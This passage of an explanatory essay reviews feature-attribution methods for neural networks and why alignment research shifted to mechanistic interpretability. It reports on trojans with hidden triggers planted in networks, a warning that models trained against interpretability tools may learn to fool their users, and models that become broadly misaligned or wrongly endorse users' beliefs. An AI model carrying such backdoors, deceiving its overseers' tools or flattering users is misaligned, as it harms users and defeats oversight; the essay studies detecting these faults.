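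Gradient maps also produced false alarms. Adebayo and colleagues compared gradient maps of dog pictures that contained the tag with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the faulty network's maps scored 0.71 and the sound network's scored 0.76, even though the sound network ignored the tag. Someone who saw the tag highlighted therefore could not have told which network had the fault.

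In LIME's husky and wolf study, most students noticed the snow without being warned about it, but the pictures they saw included a misclassified husky in snow. People who see only images without the cue cannot notice it. Adebayo and colleagues did not test text, where a suspicious word may be easier to spot than a blurred background. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* suggests more optimistically in its subtitle that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown shortcuts.

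Ross and colleagues had already proposed a way to search for such faults. They train a model, mark the features with the largest gradients as irrelevant, and train another model with the penalty applied to those features. They repeat this so that each new model has to rely on different features, and an expert then chooses among the models. On the digits with grey squares, the second model recovered normal accuracy although nobody had marked the squares by hand, but some later models used the squares again. On the newsgroup posts about atheism and Christianity, the most important words changed from one model to the next, and accuracy on test posts was unstable.

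### Tracing a prediction to training examples

A heat map shows which words mattered but not why the model learned to use them. Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov argued in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) that this limits the use of heat maps for debugging, and that scores for single words necessarily fail on tasks that depend on relations between words. They turned to influence functions, which Koh and Liang had adapted from statistics to modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017).

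The method estimates how a prediction would change if one training example counted for slightly more or less:

influence of example i = g_test · H⁻¹ g_i

Here g_test is the gradient of the loss for the prediction in question and g_i is the same gradient for training example i, both with respect to the model's weights. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, and its inverse converts a small change in the training data into a change in the weights. A positive influence means the example supports the prediction.

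The formula is exact only under conditions that BERT does not meet, so Han and colleagues checked it by retraining the model. Removing the 10 per cent of training examples that most supported a prediction lowered the model's confidence by 6.0 points on film reviews and 11.6 points on sentence pairs. Removing a random 10 per cent lowered it by 1.7 points on film reviews and hardly changed it on sentence pairs.

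On film reviews, influence and gradient times input broadly agreed. Training examples that contained a review's highest-scoring word tended to have more influence on the prediction for that review. On sentence pairs, such examples tended to have less influence. This doesn't establish that the heat maps were wrong, and the comparison used only 50 reviews and 30 sentence pairs.

In one example, a model correctly decided that "The manager was encouraged by the secretary" implies "The secretary encouraged the manager". In the training pairs that influence functions ranked as most supportive of this answer, the second sentence mostly repeated words from the first, and in one pair the two were identical. This suggests that the model may have been using word overlap, which is hard to see in a heat map.

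But the reader still has to make that guess and be looking at the right prediction. In Adebayo and colleagues' study, people who had not been warned gave the sound and faulty models the same rating when they saw influential training images. The method also needs the training data, and scoring 10,000 examples for one prediction took Han and colleagues about ten minutes on a graphics processor.

### The impossibility theorem

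Suppose someone has the integrated-gradients scores for "not good", −2.0 and +0.5, and wants to know what deleting "good" would do. At least two models fit these scores:

F(a,b) = −0.5a + 2b − 3ab

G(a,b) = −2a + 0.5b

Classifiers F and G both give "not good" a logit of −1.5 and an empty text a logit of 0, and their Shapley values are the same. Deleting "good" raises the logit by 1.0 in F but lowers it by 0.5 in G, so the Shapley values don't show whether deleting the word will raise or lower the logit.

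*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general result of this kind for small changes to a numerical input. The result applies to every method that is complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. Linear here means that when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input's score depends only on that input's function.

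With a single input, completeness fixes the score at the model's output minus its output at the baseline. The following four models have an input of 1 and a baseline of 0:

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Score | Slope at 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x | 0 | 1 | 1 | +1 |
| The smaller of 3x and 2 − x | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| The smaller of 2x and 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The larger of x and 1 − x | 1 | 1 | 0 | +1 |

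The first three models have the same score, but a slight increase in x raises the output of one, lowers that of another and leaves the third unchanged. The last model has a score of zero, although its output responds to x exactly as the first model's does. The gradient would differ between the first two models because it does not depend on the baseline.

Linearity extends the argument to many input features, since in a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score must equal the change in its own function between the baseline and the input. Bilodeau and colleagues showed that a model can have any behaviour near the input together with any score, as long as its function bends the right way between the input's neighbourhood and the baseline.

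Now take any rule that uses the score to decide between two behaviours, such as "the output rises" and "the output falls". Let specificity be the rule's lowest chance of being right among models with the first behaviour, and sensitivity its lowest chance among models with the second. The theorem is

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no rule can guarantee a better result than guessing.

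The theorem rests on two assumptions. First, the input can vary around its current value, and the baseline lies at least partly outside the range of changes being considered. Second, the class of possible models is rich enough to include functions with the necessary bends, as ordinary ReLU networks of moderate size are. The theorem does not hold for linear models, whose attributions show exactly how the output responds to changes in the input.

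The theorem doesn't establish how often the scores mislead in practice, because specificity and sensitivity are worst-case measures. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that for one simple family of polynomials, the sign of the score disagrees with the slope between a quarter and half of the time, a poor result but still better than chance. They also trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment, both at predicting whether raising a feature would raise the output and at detecting whether the output was sensitive to it. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on images.

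None of the experiments used text, where people usually ask about deleting a word rather than changing its embedding slightly. Bilodeau and colleagues say that their proof would extend to inputs with more than a few possible values, but a word that is either present or absent has only two, so the theorem doesn't directly cover deletion. F and G show that the same ambiguity can still arise. The theorem is relevant to the training penalties, because a score of zero for "gay" would not have proved that the word had stopped affecting Liu and Avci's network, so they needed the templates.

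### Replies to the theorem

One response is to give up completeness, which *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) calls overly restrictive. The paper keeps only linearity and builds attributions for complex models from those of very simple ones. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* takes the theorem to mean that choosing a method amounts to choosing which axioms to keep.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proposes scoring groups of features together, because scores for individual features can fail even on simple functions with one group of correlated features. The phrase "not good" would then get its own score. Jessica's blog post *explainable ai works but only when we dont need it* (2023) describes a talk by the computer scientist Ulrike von Luxburg on a related approach, which adds scores for combinations of features to the Shapley values. The explanation is exact if it includes combinations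 as large as the largest that interact in the model. For F, that means adding one score for the pair. A text of 20 words has 190 pairs and more than a million combinations, so an exact explanation may be too long to read.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a different theorem, that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof checker Lean has verified the proof. The intuition is that two equally good models can rely on different words, such as "dull" and "tedious" in the earlier example, so a ranking that is faithful to each model has to change between them.

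As an alternative to attributions, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model on many altered inputs, although *Sum-of-Parts* criticises them for offering only negative results. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect more than 90 per cent of models whose output changes by over 1 per cent when ten features, such as the pixels of a watermark, change by 5 per cent. This assumes a limit on how steeply the output can change, and the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features. To test a single suspect word, a developer can replace it in a few hundred texts and count how many predictions change.

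## Why alignment research took other routes, 2019–2026

To judge whether a model is aligned, a developer needs to know how it will behave in untested situations and whether it has learned an unintended aim. An attribution shows only which words mattered for one output. Suppose a chatbot praises a user's risky business plan, and a heat map highlights "all my savings". The chatbot may have learned to please people who have a lot at stake, or it may have learned from its training data that founders who invest their own money tend to succeed. Both explanations fit the heat map, but they predict different behaviour in other conversations.

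An attribution also covers only the words in the text. In the following invented sentiment models, a is 1 if a review contains "good", and t is 1 if it contains a secret trigger word:

H(a,t) = 2a

T(a,t) = 2a − 6at

In a review without the trigger, t is 0, and deleting words does not change it. Gradient times input, deletion, LIME, integrated gradients and the Shapley value therefore all give "good" a score of 2 in both models. The difference shows only in a review that contains the trigger, and anyone who had such a review would see the logit fall from 2 to −4 without a heat map.

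Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, make this objection to every method that relies on an existing dataset. They also tested what attribution can do when the user does have the right inputs. They trained an image network to follow 12 trojans, hidden rules that each produce a wrong class when a certain trigger appears. A small picture of a smiley face made the network classify images as "bullfrog" 95.8 per cent of the time. They then ran 16 attribution methods on images that contained a trigger patch and compared each heat map with the patch's position, and most methods struggled to beat an edge detector.

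The right method found a single planted token in text almost every time, so these poor results on images may not apply to text, though the argument about missing inputs still does. Casper and colleagues had more success with seven methods that construct a triggering image from scratch, but these also left much room for improvement.

### Reward functions and a game-playing agent, 2020

Some alignment researchers did use attribution for diagnosis. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) applied it to reward functions, which score the situations an AI agent brings about so that the agent can be trained to reach high-scoring ones. When people cannot write down exactly what they want, a model can learn the reward function from their behaviour or preferences, but it may learn the wrong thing. In one of their examples, a model trained on human driving learns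 to reward braking when the brake indicator on the dashboard is lit, even though the indicator lights up only as a result of braking.

In one experiment, an agent in a simple grid game had to reach a goal square in one of two corners. The correct reward was 1 if the agent's move took it onto the goal and 0 otherwise, so calculating it required the picture from before the move, which showed where the goal was. A gradient map showed that the learned reward function depended almost entirely on the picture after the move. Michaud and colleagues guessed that the function gave a reward whenever no goal was visible, since the agent hides the goal by standing on it.

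They tested the guess with edited pictures. When they removed the goal, the output was close to 1 instead of 0. When they put goals in both corners and the agent on one of them, the output was close to 0 instead of 1. With many goals on the grid, the output was strongly negative.

This was a real fault in the reward function. Michaud and colleagues imagine adding an object that makes all the goals disappear, and an agent trained on this function would seek it out. But in a version of the game with two goals, agents trained on the faulty function did almost as well as agents trained on the correct one. The heat map helped predict when the reward would be wrong, but not whether the error would make an agent misbehave.

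In the video game Seaquest, the learned reward function relied on the score display, which changes as soon as the player earns a point. In Breakout, where the display updates one step late, the function relied on the ball instead. For these games, the researchers used a form of deletion, blurring parts of the screen and measuring how the output changed. They report that integrated gradients and Shapley values performed poorly in their setting. They recommend using saliency maps to suggest hypotheses and edited inputs to test them, much as Mudrakarta and colleagues had done with questions.

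*Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) studied an agent trained to play CoinRun, a game in which it must avoid obstacles and reach a coin. Part of the network estimated the agent's chance of success. The researchers divided this estimate among features of an internal layer rather than among pixels. Many of these features detected objects such as coins, enemies and buzzsaws.

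The resulting display explained some of the network's mistakes. The estimate once rose from 95 to 98 per cent because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin, and once fell from 94 to 85 per cent because it mistook the agent, crouching against a mottled background, for a buzzsaw.

Hilton and colleagues checked their interpretation by editing the network's weights to make it blind to buzzsaws, and then had it play 10,000 levels:

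| Cause of failure | Original network | Edited to ignore buzzsaws |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Buzzsaw | 0.37% | 12.76% |
| Enemy moving left | 0.16% | 0.16% |
| Enemy moving right | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Other or several causes | 0.08% | 0.05% |

The edit affected almost nothing but buzzsaws, which is much stronger evidence than a convincing picture. However, it did not completely blind the network to them. When the researchers made buzzsaws invisible to the original network, it failed 32.2 per cent of levels because of them. The edited network failed less often, so it must have had other ways of detecting them.

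Alignment researchers knew about attribution, since both projects used it to find out what a whole model had learned. But both projects involved images, and both needed a further experiment to confirm what attribution had suggested.

### Reasons that researchers gave

*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019) is an early statement of a different approach. Evan Hubinger wrote the blog post after long discussions with Olah, who led an interpretability team at OpenAI. Olah wanted developers to audit a network before releasing it, using tools that would find problems reliably without the developers having to "get lucky". LIME's users, by contrast, had needed to open the right newsgroup post to find a problem, or have SP-LIME choose that post for them.

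Olah's team measured its progress with an auditing game. One researcher secretly changes a network, for example so that it classifies any image containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another has to work out the change from the network alone, without looking at the images it gets wrong. A heat map would be little help because the auditor does not know which image to apply it to.

According to Hubinger, Olah thought that with enough effort, people could turn a network back into readable code, even if the code were as long as the core of an operating system. Olah contrasted this with interpretability work that tries to approximate what networks do in particular cases, a description that fits LIME well.

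*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) reports that Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish the study of circuits, which are connected groups of components inside a network, from saliency methods. Olah first used the term publicly in 2020 and has confirmed this purpose more than once. The paper adds that saliency methods were meeting growing scepticism at the time, and cites the 2018 randomization tests among other work. It seems reasonable to infer that the failed tests were one reason for the new name.

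The scepticism came largely from work on images. More encouraging results for text appeared later, after mechanistic interpretability had begun as a movement. In 2021, for instance, Kokhlikyan and colleagues found that integrated-gradients scores for BERT changed completely when they randomized its output layer, and Bastings and colleagues found planted tokens with a simple gradient norm. The movement's founders had good reason to distrust heat maps over photographs, but nobody had yet shown that heat maps over text were as unreliable.

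In *Toward Transparent AI*, Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022) survey more than 300 works on the internal parts of networks. They leave out input attribution, which they call valuable, for reasons that do not depend on how well it performs. They chose internal methods partly because of interest in them at the time, and partly because they suit certain goals, including editing a model by hand and detecting knowledge that it has but does not show. They point out that one cannot, by definition, recognise deception from a model's behaviour in use alone.

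The attribution methods of 2016 and 2017 are seriously limited because, in principle, one could learn everything their attributions contain by running the model on enough altered inputs. LIME and KernelSHAP use only a model's outputs, and integrated gradients is implementation invariant, meaning it gives the same attributions for any two networks that compute the same function. Sundararajan and colleagues counted this invariance as an advantage. But if a researcher suspects that a model contains information that its outputs do not reveal, these methods cannot supply the missing evidence from inside the network.

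### Two research communities

Saphra and Wiegreffe also document a social division. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) had studied the internals of language models since about 2016 and had held a popular workshop on the subject since 2018. The mechanistic interpretability researchers who turned to language models in 2021 mostly came from outside NLP, many of them motivated by arguments that AI might threaten human survival. Until mid-2023 they published mainly on blogs and forums, and NLP researchers complained that the newcomers were reinventing existing methods.

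This division probably slowed the spread of results such as those on planted tokens. It doesn't explain why attribution in particular fell out of favour, because the newcomers overlooked the NLP literature on other methods too, yet soon rediscovered several of them. These included probes, small classifiers trained to read information from a network's internal activity. If unfamiliarity had been the main obstacle, attribution heat maps should have come back just as quickly, especially since Olah and others from image research already knew them well.

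Saphra and Wiegreffe's history also qualifies the idea that attribution was the standard toolkit for text. They write that NLP researchers only occasionally borrowed saliency methods from image research, and mainly studied internal vectors, attention, probes and individual neurons. Most papers in Danilevsky and colleagues' survey did score features, but that survey left out the kind of work Saphra and Wiegreffe describe. Attribution was the usual way to justify a classifier's prediction to someone, but even in NLP, people who wanted to understand the model itself tended to use other methods.

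### Reasons that remain inferences

Three other reasons are plausible, but the evidence for them is indirect. The first is that lawmakers, funders and companies wanted explanations of individual decisions. That demand is well documented and helps explain why researchers developed so many local methods. It explains less about alignment researchers, who could use the methods for their own purposes, as Michaud and colleagues did. Many practitioners in companies also wanted explanations of the model as a whole.

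Another explanation is that language models changed from classifying text to writing it. A sentiment classifier has one or a few scores to explain. A chatbot that reads a 200-token prompt and writes a 300-token answer makes 300 predictions, each of which depends on the prompt and everything written so far. Scoring every earlier token for each prediction produces 104,850 scores.

The shift to generated text made attributions much harder to read, but it came too late to explain why alignment research first took other routes. Olah's preference for understanding whole networks dates from 2019 at the latest, when his team's main examples were image classifiers. Attribution could also still be applied to generated text. Sundararajan and colleagues had attributed translations token by token in 2017, and Ding and Koehn tested attributions of next-word predictions in 2021. The shift probably discouraged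 researchers from returning to heat maps.

Human feedback may have had a similar effect. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI had people rank a model's answers, trained a reward model to predict the rankings, and trained the language model to earn high predicted rewards. A developer can discourage an unwanted kind of answer this way without knowing which words led to it. The attribution penalties of 2017 to 2020, by contrast, required a list of features or words the model should not rely on.

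The dates also don't fit human feedback as the original cause, and interpretability researchers had already argued that it made their work more necessary. Hubinger's post quotes an article Olah co-wrote, which warns that feedback may not correct a fault that rarely appears during training. The article suggests that people could also give feedback on how a model reaches its decisions, so that it learns to make them for the right reasons. But it adds that a model trained to look right in an interpretability tool may learn to fool the tool's users. Training a model on its attribution scores carries the same risk.

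Unlike classifiers, many newer language models write out their reasoning before they answer. OpenAI found it useful to inspect this reasoning when studying emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad answers becomes misaligned much more broadly. Unlike a heat map, written reasoning can include a stated aim. OpenAI cautioned that this approach may not keep working and that it does not apply to models that write no reasoning. GPT-4o is one such model, so OpenAI examined its internal activity and found a feature it associated with a "misaligned persona".

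### The same mathematics inside the network

When researchers turned to models' internal parts, they kept using the formulas behind input attribution. An attribution method divides a function's output among a set of numbers, which can be neuron activations instead of word embeddings. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021), Damai Dai and colleagues applied integrated gradients to individual neurons in BERT, increasing each neuron's activation from zero to its actual value, to find the neurons involved in recalling a particular fact. Räuker and colleagues cite this kind of search as a useful application, but warn that a gradient-based explanation is only as good as the straight-line approximation behind it.

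To measure the effect of an internal part directly, one can replace its activation with the activation it had on another input and run the rest of the model. This is activation patching. It needs a separate run for each part, which is slow in a network with thousands of neurons and impractical with millions of learned features. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once with a first-order formula:

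change in output ≈ (a′ − a) × ∂F/∂a

Here a is the part's activation, a′ is the replacement, and F is the output. The formula is gradient times input again, with a′ as the baseline. The sign is reversed because the formula gives the effect of removing the original activation.

The method has therefore inherited the problems of earlier gradient-based attribution. It can miss the effect of a saturated part entirely, and it counts an interaction between two parts twice. But researchers can now use its estimates to choose a few promising parts, then patch those parts to measure their actual effects. In 2024, Saphra and Wiegreffe described gradient-based attribution as another tool of mechanistic interpretability, although the field had taken that name to distinguish itself from such methods.

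### Tracing misaligned answers to learned features

*Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025), from OpenAI, is the clearest use of attribution for alignment diagnosis. The method starts from the features that a sparse autoencoder finds in a model's internal activity. Dupre la Tour and Mossing typically use an autoencoder with about two million features, far too many to test one at a time.

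They take an answer the model has written and ask how much less likely the answer would become if they set one feature to its average level. Their estimate for feature i at prompt token t is

δ = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

where a is the model's internal activity at that token, ā is its average over many prompts, and d is the direction in that activity which represents the feature. The gradient g shows how the loss changes with the activity, and the loss is low when the answer is likely. A feature gets a high score if it is unusually active and if more of it would make the answer more likely. Dupre la Tour and Mossing distinguish this from the plain gradient, which finds features that could have produced the answer whether or not they were active. Bastings and Filippova had drawn the same distinction between sensitivity and saliency for words.

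Many features make any fluent answer more likely, so the method compares a bad answer with a good one to the same prompt. Suppose a feature is 3 units above its average, and g · d is −0.2 for the bad answer and +0.1 for the good one. The scores are 0.6 and −0.3, and the difference of 0.9 suggests that the feature pushed the model towards the bad answer. The feature's activity is the same in both cases because the prompt is the same, so the difference comes entirely from the gradients. If a feature helps both answers equally, the difference is zero.

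Dupre la Tour and Mossing applied the method to two misaligned models. The first had been trained to give inaccurate health information and had become misaligned more broadly. They compared 35 pairs of its answers and selected the 100 features with the largest differences. The second sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it should not have, and they compared 148 pairs of its answers.

They then tested the selected features by steering, which means artificially raising or lowering a feature while the model writes. Another model, GPT-5, graded the answers. They compared the selected features with the 100 features whose activity differed most between the misaligned model and an aligned one. In both cases, more of the selected features changed the behaviour, and the average change was larger.

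Raising one feature increased misalignment by 53 per cent and undesirable endorsement by 40 per cent, more than any other feature the researchers tested. The feature was active on heated political writing, and they called it "provocative". A heat map over the prompts could hardly have shown that two such different faults had a common source.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing explain that learned features work better than words for this purpose because the same features occur across all tokens and prompts, so averaging their scores over many texts reduces the noise from particular wordings. Pooling the scores of words had worked less well, because "good" may be praise in one review and part of a complaint in the next.

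But the method still starts from bad answers that somebody has already found, so it can help explain a known fault but does not solve the problem Casper and colleagues raised of faults that no available input reveals. Its scores are also estimates, and Dupre la Tour and Mossing acknowledge that the approximation is poor where the function is flat. They suggest integrated gradients or relevance propagation as possible refinements.

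### SHAP scores for learned features

In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested whether SHAP identifies the learned features that affect a model's output. They used GPT-2 Small, an old language model with 124 million parameters, and broke the activity of one of its layers into 32,768 features. They then trained two probes to predict the sentiment of SST-2 sentences from these features. The linear probe was 76.1 per cent accurate, and the other, a small neural network, was 73.5 per cent accurate.

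The researchers then used SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input to explain the probes' predictions. To measure the features' real effects, they raised each of 116 features inside GPT-2 and recorded the change in the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. The table gives the rank correlation between the averaged attribution scores and these effects, ignoring signs under "importance" and including them under "direction".

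| Scores | Importance | Direction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SHAP, linear probe | 0.256 | −0.054 (not significant) |
| Weights of the linear probe | 0.096 (not significant) | 0.410 |
| SHAP, neural probe | 0.279 | −0.157 (not significant) |
| Integrated gradients, neural probe | 0.278 | −0.046 (not significant) |
| Gradient times input, neural probe | 0.197 (not significant) | −0.031 (not significant) |

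SHAP's scores were thus only weakly related to how much a feature mattered, and not detectably related to whether the feature made the output more positive or more negative. On the neural probe, the three attribution methods agreed much better with one another (correlations between 0.42 and 0.80). Agreement between methods is therefore poor evidence that any of them is right.

The weak correlation is weaker evidence against SHAP than it looks, because it reflects the faults of the probes as well as those of the attributions. SHAP explained the probes, and its scores for the linear probe were exact, but the interventions measured GPT-2. A probe can predict sentiment from a feature that GPT-2 hardly uses when it chooses the next word, so even a perfectly faithful explanation of the probe can be wrong about GPT-2. Xie and Al-Moubayed made this comparison deliberately, because people usually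 want to understand the language model.

The failure on direction probably has a simpler cause, sampling noise. For the linear probe, a feature's averaged SHAP score is its weight multiplied by the difference between its mean activity in the evaluated sentences and in 100 background sentences. Both sets were random samples from SST-2, so this difference is mostly noise, and multiplying by it makes the score's sign nearly arbitrary. This would explain why the weights alone correlated with direction at 0.41 while the SHAP scores did not.

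Scores for individual sentences, which avoid this averaging, did somewhat better. Among features active in a sentence, their correlation with direction was 0.144 for the linear probe and 0.094 for the neural one, compared with −0.311 and −0.438 for the averaged scores. Averaging the local scores into a model-level explanation removed information they had contained.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew which features had changed. SHAP ranked a changed feature above an unchanged one 79 per cent of the time after they added a clause expressing sentiment to a neutral sentence, but only 52 per cent of the time, hardly better than chance, after they deleted a sentence's only sentiment word. SHAP was thus much better at detecting what was present than what was absent. Heat maps have a similar limit, since they cannot shade a missing word. These results come from one small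 model, one layer and one task, so they are a warning about SHAP on learned features more than a general verdict.

### Attributing generated text to the prompt

Meanwhile, researchers have continued to develop input attribution for language models. The usual approach treats each generated token as a classification, scores the prompt tokens for each one, and adds up the scores. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, object that this ignores how earlier parts of an answer influence later parts, which matters most when a model reasons step by step.

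Suppose a model reads two facts, writes an intermediate step and then gives its answer. The intermediate step depends 80 per cent on fact A and 20 per cent on fact B. The answer depends 10 per cent on fact A directly, 30 per cent on fact B directly, and 60 per cent on the intermediate step. Counting only direct influence makes fact B look three times as important for the answer as fact A. If one passes the influence of the intermediate step back to the facts, the shares become

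fact A: 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.58

fact B: 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.42

and fact A is now the more important.

Walker and Ewetz do this for every token or sentence in an answer. Their attribution graph links each part of the answer to everything before it, with weights that add up to 1. On versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 3, this improved the faithfulness of existing attribution methods by up to 40 per cent on average. Anthropic's attribution graphs of 2025 share the name but trace influence among learned features inside a model.

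To make the links add up to 1, the method sets all negative scores to zero, so a prompt word that made the answer less likely disappears from the explanation. Walker and Ewetz cite Guided Backpropagation as a precedent, but that method did poorly in the randomization tests. Sixt and colleagues had shown that passing only positive shares through many layers makes the explanations of different outputs converge. The same could happen over a long chain of reasoning. Walker and Ewetz describe their graph as an abstraction for tracing influence, not as an account of the model's internal computation.

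The choice of method still matters a great deal on current models. Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, ran deletion tests on Llama-3.1-8B, using factual statements, questions about a passage and IMDB reviews. They measured the probability of the correct next token when only the highest-scored tokens remained, and subtracted its probability when those tokens were missing. Higher results are better:

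| Method | Factual statements | Questions about a passage | IMDB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |
| Gradient | 10.80 | −3.27 | 0.06 |
| Gradient times input | 8.69 | 29.15 | 1.69 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |
| Average attention | 19.21 | 72.40 | 11.53 |
| Layer-wise target propagation | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 |

The plain gradient was little better than random scores on factual statements and worse on the other two tasks. Attention, which had been controversial in 2019, beat integrated gradients on all three. Jantsch and colleagues' own method, which traces the predicted token backwards through the network in one pass, did best. It can score either prompt tokens or internal parts, so the two kinds of attribution now use largely the same mathematics. But the test removes tokens by replacing their embeddings with zeros, which Hase and colleagues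 had found to reduce BERT's accuracy much more than using a mask token.

Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, avoid damaged text by treating a prompt token as unknown. A token's score is

A = log [ P(response | prompt) / P(response | prompt with that token unknown) ]

The lower probability is an average over every token that could fill the gap, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each one given the rest of the prompt. A token that doubles the probability of the response scores log 2, or 0.69.

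This method is close to input marginalization and has the same weakness. If a token is highly predictable from the rest of the prompt, its score will be close to zero however heavily the model relies on it. BERT, for example, gave "hot" a probability of 0.9997 before "air balloons". With that probability, the average must be at least 0.9997 times the original probability of the response, so the score can be no higher than 0.0003. Shilpika and colleagues tried the method on eight models and seven prompts. They offer the scores to users as a guide to the uncertain or unstable parts of a response, and do not claim to describe how a model reaches its decisions.
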